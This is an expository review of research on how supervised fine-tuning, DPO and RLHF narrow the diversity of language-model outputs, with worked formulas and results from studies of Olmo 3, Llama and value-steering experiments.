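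Training also concentrates the output when there are many possible answers and raters have no strong opinions. In a hypothetical case, ten rent policies each start with 10 per cent of a model's answers, and their rewards rise in steps of 0.05. Raters would split about 51 to 49 between neighbouring policies and only 61 to 39 between the best and the worst. At β = 0.1, the top policy gets 40 per cent of the answers and the effective number of answers falls from 10 to 5.3. At β = 0.05, the figures are 63 per cent and 2.8.

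These values of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses their ratio. Doubling every gap between rewards has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and that β can then correct the scale. A low β alone is therefore weak evidence that a developer's objective requires a narrow model.

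### When the starting model is already lopsided

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their simplest case has no KL penalty. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, the model earns the highest average reward by always giving that one.

The penalty prevents this but biases the tuned model towards whatever the starting model favoured. At β = 1, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the starting model recommends zoning reform over rent caps by 90 to 10, while raters prefer rent caps by 70 to 30. The odds for zoning reform are then 9 × (30 ÷ 70), or 3.9 to 1, so the tuned model recommends it 79 per cent of the time, even though most raters prefer rent caps. If the starting model favours one answer strongly enough, the raters' preferences have almost no effect.

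Better data collection would not remove this bias, because the calculation already assumes a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues also show that the bias remains when other common measures of distance replace KL.

To see how unevenly real starting models divide probability between answers, researchers generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available models, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason. If each token has a probability of one half, a ten-token answer is 1,024 times as likely as a twenty-token one.

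That makes the experiment weaker evidence about viewpoints than about individual texts. Any one wording of a long argument for rent caps may be very improbable, but thousands of other wordings make the same case, and their probabilities add up. If all texts with one viewpoint received the same reward, the formula for the optimum would apply to the viewpoint's total probability, which is the assumption in the 50/50 example. When rewards differ within a viewpoint, training also shifts probability towards its highest-scoring texts, so the wording and arguments can become less varied even if the balance of views stays the same.

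### Raters' preference for familiar text

Reward gaps need not come from disagreements about substance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of mode collapse to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer text that seems conventional. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model of the reward is:

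r(y) = true quality + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

The starting model's probability serves as a measure of how typical an answer is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum, and leaving out the noise, gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, much as a low temperature does. If three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, an exponent of γ = 2 changes them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

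To test for the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. They estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating when its typicality relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

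These estimates can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole text, which gives an exponent of only 1.03 at β = 0.1. Even that exponent can matter, because whole answers can differ enormously in log-probability. The effect is easier to interpret as odds. In the smaller of the two estimates, a one-standard-deviation advantage in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, larger than the gap from a 55/45 split. At β = 0.1, training with a gap of that size would multiply the more typical answer's probability relative to its rival by 33.

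Matching pairs on correctness rules out only one alternative explanation. Clear writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect real quality. In a second test in *Verbalized Sampling*, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, across four datasets. This test did not match the answers on quality, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

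There is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers more often than correctness would justify. It is less certain how much of the collapse in finished models this explains. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the bias is real, collecting more comparisons from the same kind of raters will not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

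### A target with a single peak

Developers often describe the KL penalty as a safeguard for diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what distribution the penalised objective specifies if training succeeds completely. Comparing two answers removes Z from the formula:

ln[π*(A) ÷ π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] ÷ β

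They call a target multimodal if all high-reward answers have a high probability. Two common situations fail that test.

In one case, rewards vary and the penalty is weak. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, but their rewards differ by 0.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

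In the other, rewards are equal but starting probabilities are not. This is typical of RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. The last term of the equation drops out, so if one correct method starts out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. The rarer method may still become more common in absolute terms as wrong answers disappear.

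*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every answer with some probability in the starting model keeps a probability above zero. The two results seem to conflict, but both are correct, because a probability above zero can be as small as one in 10^43, which makes no difference to any user.

The coefficient β also affects which answer is most likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. At the optimum, the common answer is more likely if β is above 0.13, and the rarer, better answer is more likely if β is below it. A strong penalty can therefore preserve only as much variety as the starting model had, and it can also preserve that model's tendency to give familiar but mediocre answers.

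Another proposed cause is the direction of the KL measure. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the answers that the model in training gives, so dropping an answer altogether adds only a limited penalty. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so dropping one makes the penalty infinite. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, training with reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from simple distributions that cannot fit several peaks at once, a limit that does not apply to language models. They find that forward KL can also produce a concentrated target. In the 55/45 example, their formula for forward KL gives the favoured view 81 per cent at β = 0.1 and 89 per cent at β = 0.05, compared with 88 and 98 per cent for reverse KL.

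Their own experiment suggests that both accounts may be partly right. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio between the two numbers. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process pushed the model past the optimum, perhaps by reinforcing chance runs of one number.

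### How DPO treats the losing answer

DPO aims for the same optimum as RLHF. For a pair with winner W and loser L, its loss is:

loss = −ln[1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m))]

m = β × ln[π(W) ÷ π_ref(W)] − β × ln[π(L) ÷ π_ref(L)]

The margin m measures how much the winner has gained on the loser since training began. If 55 per cent of the labels for a pair favour W and 45 per cent favour L, the best margin is 0.20, the same gap as before. But if the dataset contains the pair only once, with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. A narrow preference then has the same effect on training as a unanimous one, unless similar pairs with the opposite label limit the margin.

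The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it can improve without the winner becoming more likely. Suppose W falls from 20 to 10 per cent while L falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent. W was 4 times as likely as L and is now 20 times as likely, so the loss has improved even though both answers have become rarer. The 14.5 percentage points they lost have gone to answers that no rater compared.

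*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of the losing answer, L, than to that of the winning answer, W, by a factor of π(W) ÷ π(L). Once W is 20 times as likely as L, lowering L's probability by a tenth of a percentage point improves the loss about 20 times as much as raising W's by the same amount. This imbalance applies to absolute changes in probability; on a logarithmic scale, the two effects are equal. *AdaDPO* (2026) likewise concludes that DPO suppresses losing answers far more than it promotes winning ones.

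Experiments confirm that DPO can make preferred answers less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". In every run, across three models, the preferred token's probability fell by between 21 and 96 percentage points. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

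DPO takes probability away from rejected answers, and where that probability goes matters as much for diversity as the loss itself. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that it can go to outputs that were already likely, which would narrow the distribution further. The one-token experiments show that it can also go to outputs nobody intended. The mathematics of DPO therefore explains why rejected answers disappear but doesn't reliably predict what replaces them.

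### How far training goes towards the optimum

These optima describe the result of training to completion on a model that can represent any distribution. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, often on purpose. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias they describe, but it cannot remove it, because every step still moves the model towards a biased target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that under idealised conditions the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at a steady rate during training. The ratio itself therefore changes exponentially and depends heavily on how long training lasts.

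In practice, this training can reduce variety only slightly and leave a model far from giving a single answer. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, its average number of distinct answers to creative prompts went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, both changes well within the margin of error. A score for variety of meaning fell more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.19.

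The theory also does not predict narrowing for every question, because views with equal rewards keep their starting proportions. Exact ties are normal when a program marks answers right or wrong, but probably rare when a reward model scores each text to many decimal places. With such scores, small and arbitrary differences can matter as much as real preferences.

Developers also choose the target of training. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers end up equally likely, and Xiao and colleagues change the penalty so that the optimum matches how raters' preferences are split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that even after standard tuning, outputs can be more varied than the distribution they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

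## How much diversity each training stage removes, and whether alignment is the cause

The formulas for preference training describe where a model would end up if training ran to completion. Researchers measure how much variety real training removes by comparing versions of the same model from before and after each stage. Early comparisons gave conflicting results about which stage was responsible. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Later studies attributed sameness in stories to DPO and sameness in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues objected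 that these studies attributed the loss to training methods without checking whether the training data was responsible.

### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 makes such a check possible because its developers released the model at every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the same prompts from 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and school mathematics to stories and contested questions. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

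All the versions were trained from one base model. The Think route uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with SFT answers from two other models. The Instruct route uses the same three stages, but its SFT answers come from a wider set of sources and omit the written reasoning. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, in six variants. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity (mean pairwise distance) as a percentage of the base model's score.

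| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's SFT restored 24 points of diversity, even though its figure is −38, because the developers started from the Think version that had just lost 62 per cent. DPO then removed 23 points. The wider range of sources probably explains the recovery, but retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect. Nobody trained an Instruct version straight from the base model, so comparing the two SFT figures does not isolate the effect of the data.

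The largest loss of diversity in the table occurred while the model learned to imitate two other models' answers, before any training on preferences. A developer with no interest in a model's values could therefore cause a similar loss by training it to imitate too few sources.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, but most of them also improved little. Their first answers to school mathematics problems were right 50 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. Diversity also depended on the type of reward. The variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent on average, while the one trained on code kept 88 per cent.

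Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On school mathematics, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. On a set of code-reading problems, SFT lowered Instruct's diversity by 9 points and DPO by 63.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They concluded that diversity did not recover, but in their figures it roughly doubled on three summarisation tasks, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts. The summaries also got worse. On one set of news articles, the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98 to 50 per cent. On contested questions, diversity rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, so there at least the narrowing seems to be in the model's weights.

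Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 lowered the base model's diversity by about 11 per cent compared with its recommended setting. The comparison therefore slightly understates the loss of diversity, and temperature is not a serious alternative explanation for it.

### Stories and contested questions

Two of the 15 tasks are most relevant to homogenisation because they have many acceptable answers. One uses PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, and the other involves writing short stories.

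| | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: effective number of answers, out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| PRISM: variety of wording | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| PRISM: contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Stories: effective number of answers, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Stories: variety of wording | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

As in stories, the finished models' replies on PRISM used more varied words to express more similar content. A reader comparing two replies could easily miss the change. This pattern is typical of open-ended tasks, but on school mathematics Think's wording also became more uniform, with its score falling from 0.45 to 0.32.

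On PRISM, the finished Think model's contradiction score stayed above 1, meaning that conflicts between its answers outweighed agreements, while the finished Instruct model's score dropped below 1. This suggests that Instruct's answers became more alike in the claims they make as well as in their general meaning.

Users may still prefer the narrower models. A language model acting as judge chose the finished models' replies over the base model's more than 90 per cent of the time on PRISM, and 97 per cent for stories. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons. The judge may favour conventional prose, as raters do, so these win rates are better evidence that the stories became coherent than that they became good.

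### The split between stages in other models

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested an earlier model, OLMo 2, with ten answers to each of 300 prompts. It measured diversity by how hard each new answer was for a language model to predict from the earlier ones. The researchers registered their three comparisons in advance, and diversity fell significantly at every stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The score does not depend on embeddings, so it is fairly independent support for the general finding. However, Olmo 3 Think regained a little diversity at the last stage, whereas OLMo 2 lost more.

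Yang and colleagues found that Llama base models typically had branching factors two to five times those of their tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the effective number of choices from 12 to 1.2. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. But on science questions with written reasoning, sampled at a lower temperature, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a branching factor of 1.31, barely above its tuned version's 1.28.

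Their results for separate stages depend on the model:

| Model | Fall in SFT | Fall in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| A public RLHF project | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 |

The last project also released a version trained with repeated rounds of DPO, using new comparisons drawn from the model's updated answers. This version kept more variety than the one trained with a single round. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new comparisons expose the model to answers missing from a fixed dataset.

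Fortier and colleagues asked four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT. They describe the later increases as modest, which fits Olmo better than Tülu. In the smaller Tülu model, DPO raised similarity from 0.71 to 0.80, removing about a third of the remaining distance between answers, compared with about 15 per cent in the smaller Olmo model. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of training, so the later stages mostly strengthened an existing pattern.

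These results do not support a fixed ranking of the stages by how much diversity they remove. A stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left, and the recipes differ in data as well as method. The scores also measure different things. For example, a change in how a model begins its replies can greatly reduce the branching factor without changing the range of ideas.

### Random numbers, games and poems

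Tasks that require unpredictability are a simpler test because the correct distribution of answers is known in advance. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model, in two sizes, with four tuned versions: Meta's own, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full training.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 valid replies. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, a bias people share, and Meta's tuned model gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models'. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

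When the prompt asked for ten numbers at once, every model spread its choices more evenly, and three of the larger tuned models did better than their base model. They did so partly by avoiding repeats. The tuned models most often produced sequences with no repeated numbers, whereas the base model's sequences, like truly random ones, most often contained three repetitions.

The researchers then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock, paper, scissors. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. In hide and seek, a similar opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the results for the larger models.

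| Player | Rock, paper, scissors: wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide and seek: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | about 86% |
| Base | −15 | 76% |
| Tülu after SFT | −21 | 53% |
| Tülu, full training | −34 | 33% |
| Meta's tuned version | −50 | 31% |

Finally, people compared four-line poems by the larger base model and two tuned models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant one. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems more than original ones. This evidence is only suggestive about poetry in general, because there were just four contests with five poems per model in each. It does fit the bias toward typical text that other researchers found in ratings of assistants.

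### Simulated people

Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants, so variety between simulated people matters. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words. They simulated 150 participants in each condition and asked each one twice. In one condition, prompts described different people by race, gender, home town, age and job.

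Asking each person twice separates real differences between people from random noise. If each simulated person has stable associations, that person's two answers should be closer to each other than to other people's answers, but if everyone draws from the same set of associations, the two distances should be about equal. The diversity score is based on the gap between these distances. Human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower, on average, than the versions they were compared with.

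In a second task, people and models judged which of two items was more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of a given word. For people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. Preference training lowered the models' figures by about 0.08. Unlike people, most models did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

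The comparison provides little evidence about base models, because four of the five pairs compared two models that both had some assistant training, and the one true base model gave too many unusable answers to include. The study therefore mainly measures the effect of the later, preference-based part of tuning. That effect was statistically clear but, on the colour task, small compared with the gap between people and every model. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and most of the preference data came from AI rather than people.

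### Was the convergence already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues argue that tuning reveals sameness that base training has already created. If they are right, a model could converge on an answer that its tuning data never contained. They tested this with metaphors, because it is easy to count how often a model compares time to a river.

They trained the Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general question-and-answer pairs and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. The model tended to call time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more. On average, the most common comparison for a topic appeared in 39 per cent of answers. The training had taught the model a format, but its preferences for certain comparisons must have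 come from elsewhere.

The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training data, in four separate versions:

| Comparison used in the added metaphor | How often the model then used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common | 1–12% |
| A food it had never used, such as a sandwich for time | Never |

The remaining version was the second most common comparison, and its effect fitted the same trend. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT cannot introduce convergence, because the model began to use the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times. Those copies made up less than 1 per cent of a very small dataset, and a commercial dataset with millions of examples could repeat an idea far more often.

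The researchers also prompted base models directly. The opening "Here is a metaphor about time" led to varied comparisons on its own. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of responses. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of responses, respectively.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a large Llama base model when a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word each time the base model was uncertain about the next one. The tuned model supplied most of these words early in the answer, and the branching factor then fell quickly. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates reduce diversity. A few words in an assistant's style can therefore limit a base model to a narrow set of continuations that it could already produce.

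This evidence shows that base models can converge, but several findings count against the idea that they contain one fixed answer that tuning reveals. The examples in the prompt changed the result considerably. When the prompt contained three well-worn metaphors, 99 per cent of Llama's comparisons for time were a river or a thief. When it contained three less conventional ones, 71 per cent were something else, and no single alternative exceeded 16 per cent. Tuning also seems to affect which metaphor a model prefers. Olmo 3's base model favoured a thief under the assistant-style prompt, but the published sample answers from its tuned versions all use a river.

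Base models may also have learned some of their preferences from earlier assistants. Olmo 3's base training included instruction-and-answer text, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converges more readily because it was trained on more of it. A preference that looks independent of alignment could therefore have been copied from an aligned model. The experiments with added metaphors used only one base model and one kind of writing, so they don't show how common this is.

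The two accounts are compatible if "cause" means the cause of what users receive. A base model can answer in varied or narrow ways, depending largely on the prompt, and tuning makes a narrow way the default. The river was already a likelier answer before tuning, but tuning makes a user who types a plain request more likely to receive it. The distinction matters more for a developer who wants to restore variety, because adding a few unusual examples to the SFT data may have little effect if the base model is strongly biased toward something else.

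### How much of the loss is the removal of mistakes

Another objection is that base models look diverse because they make more mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues' quality-filtered scores measure this effect on tasks with checkable answers. Real narrowing, as opposed to the removal of mistakes, accounted for 83 per cent of the lost diversity for precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for short programming problems and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval, a second programming test.

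The figures in the middle of that range are uncertain. The averages in the study's appendix imply 62 to 65 per cent for the short programming problems rather than 38, perhaps because the researchers combined the results differently. The two extremes are more reliable, since by either calculation most of the loss on precise instructions is real narrowing and most of the loss on HumanEval comes from the removal of wrong programs.

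Overall diversity can be misleading because it includes incorrect outputs. After longer training on code, one RL-Zero variant had a success rate of 67 per cent on HumanEval, up from the base model's 2 per cent, and its overall diversity rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. But among correct programs alone, diversity fell from 0.12 to 0.07, and most of the variety in the total came from programs that did not work.

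A comparison between two equally accurate models avoids this problem. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49 per cent of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. Accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the difference in diversity.

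TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides stronger evidence against the objection. On these questions, Think lost 79 per cent of the base model's diversity and Instruct lost 67 per cent, yet neither became more accurate. By the study's scoring, the base model's first answer was right 10 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 9 per cent for the finished models.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a similar loss on 200 of these questions with another model, Qwen3-14B. It sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences. All ten answers formed a single group for 1 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the tuned model. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The paper attributes the difference to alignment, since both versions share the same architecture and base training. However,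 this method can count two paraphrases as different answers. The base model's near-maximum score may partly reflect differences in wording, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the number of distinct beliefs or ideas.

No program can separate good answers from bad ones on PRISM or in stories, where the loss of variety matters more. Removing incoherent text probably explains part of that loss too, but we cannot infer how much from the results in mathematics and code.

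### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models often include several views in one longer answer. A diversity score that compares whole answers could therefore fall even when each reader sees more views than before.

This could explain some of the fall on PRISM, where replies averaged more than 700 words across all the models tested. Instruct's lower contradiction score is also consistent with this explanation, because replies that all list the same three positions would not contradict one another. To test it, researchers would have to count the positions in each reply, which Karouzos and colleagues did not do.

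The explanation that longer answers pack in several views works much less well for other tasks. A reply that gives one number from 0 to 10 cannot also give the other ten, and a player in rock, paper, scissors can make only one move. A metaphor that calls time a river does not also call it a thief. A story can combine several ideas, but it does not summarize the other stories the model might have written. All these tasks showed convergence, so this cannot be a general explanation.

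### When preference training gives more good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs than base models or models with SFT alone. This seems to contradict most of the other evidence.

Both results can be true because diversity can mean either the average distance between good answers or the number of different good answers a user can get. Suppose that in 16 attempts, a base model produces two good answers that are completely different, while a tuned model produces 15 that fall into three groups of similar answers. The base model scores higher on average distance, but the tuned model scores higher on the number of distinct good answers, with three instead of two.

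Within 16 attempts, the base Olmo 3 model produced at least one working program for 14 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, and the Instruct model did so for 98 per cent. A programmer who wants two working solutions to compare will usually have to use the Instruct model, even if its solutions are similar.

Preference training can increase the distance between correct answers, but not reliably. When Instruct went through DPO after SFT, this distance rose from 0.098 to 0.137 on school mathematics, but fell from 0.110 to 0.067 on algebra and from 0.098 to 0.059 on the short programming problems. On most of the tasks with checkable answers, the base model's correct answers were still more varied than those of either finished model, although it produced far fewer of them.

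## What happens when a model is trained toward one set of values

Olmo 3 and the other models in those comparisons learned many things at once, including mathematics and manners. A law or company policy requiring a model to reflect particular values is more specific. In the closest experiment so far, Dierking and colleagues trained a model toward one side of a disagreement over cultural values and changed nothing else. They then measured the model's default viewpoint and its ability to take the other side on request.

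### Two sides of six disagreements

The experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and student researchers reviewed them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The two actions represent opposite ends of one of six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence.

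The researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one toward each end of each dimension. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. All the training questions were multiple choice. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics.

Each test question had a neutral, a steering and a recognition version. The neutral version showed which action the model chose by default. The steering version described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, while the recognition version only asked which action matched the described side. To pass on steering or recognition, a model had to pick the matching action for both sides, so a model that always picked the same action would fail.

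The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on unseen questions. In the last two rows, the model answered in its own words, and another language model scored Llama's position from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced.

| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
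| Recognises which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers: agreement with the trained side by default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers: agreement with the side requested | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean that a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, and "steerability loss" to mean that instructions to adopt another perspective become less effective. They found both in all three model families.

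They also spread to new topics. On questions about work and family, which were absent from the training data, the Llama copies picked the trained side 99 per cent of the time and followed instructions to take either side on about 1 per cent of questions. A copy trained to give individualist answers about schools, for example, also gave them about families. Training does not always spread this widely. Jo found, with a much smaller model, that the effect on other topics depended on how closely they were related to the trained topic.

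The loss was smaller in written answers. When the researchers told the trained copies to argue for the opposite side, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. In multiple-choice questions, the same copies chose that side's action only 0.9 per cent of the time. That figure therefore greatly overstates how much someone typing an ordinary request would lose.

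### Weaker penalties and divided raters

In RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the copies more likely to pick the trained side by default, much as the formula for the optimum predicts. They picked it 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.2, which was barely more than before training. This rose to 69 per cent at β = 0.05 and 90 per cent at β = 0.02.

To imitate disagreement among raters, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on some of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, β = 0.001, the assistant chose the side it was trained toward 93 per cent of the time with a 75/25 split among raters, about the same as with unanimous raters (92 per cent). The reward model had learned the majority's rule and applied it to nearly every question, so the minority had little influence left by the time the assistant was trained. With a 55/45 split, the figure fell to 70 per cent, probably in part because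 the reward model often scored the minority's action higher.

These RLHF percentages are less reliable than the SFT results. The trained models put about 40 per cent or less of their probability on the two answer letters, and the scores compare only those two letters' probabilities. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

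The DPO results are the clearest evidence that a model can have a fixed default and still be steerable. The default became almost completely fixed at every setting, but at β = 2 the model followed instructions to take either side on more than 80 per cent of questions, compared with less than 25 per cent at β = 0.05.

### Failing to recognise the other side

A model may fail to take a requested side because it cannot tell which answer fits that side, or because it can tell but does not comply. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. On most questions where models failed to take the requested side, they also failed to recognize which answer fit it, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusal.

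They then trained the collapsed Llama copies on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from near zero to 95 per cent, while the copies' default answer stayed on the trained side for 90 per cent of questions. The researchers do not conclude that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly and practice on one may carry over to the other.

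The collapsed copies passed the recognition test only 11 per cent of the time, while random guessing would pass about 25 per cent of the time. They seem to have kept choosing the trained action regardless of the question. Since they could still argue for the other side in writing, some of their failures may reflect a multiple-choice habit rather than missing knowledge.

A second experiment, using 719 Pew Research Center survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans, also complicates the link. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. The untrained model was already far from neutral, giving the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of the test questions.

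Dierking and colleagues do not extend their results to deployed assistants, because developers usually train those on many objectives and values. Real conversations can also involve several values at once, and a user's perspective may emerge only gradually. The experiment shows the effect that training toward one set of values can have, but not how much of that training commercial models have undergone. Earlier work cited in the paper found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks, which suggests that some loss does occur in practice.

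### Political leanings after ordinary tuning

Studies of mixed, real-world tuning mostly measure the viewpoint a model expresses by default. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the US public on 1,498 Pew survey questions. Base models already matched the public poorly, and tuning on human feedback seemed to make the match worse. The tuning also moved the models toward the opinions of more liberal, educated and wealthy people.

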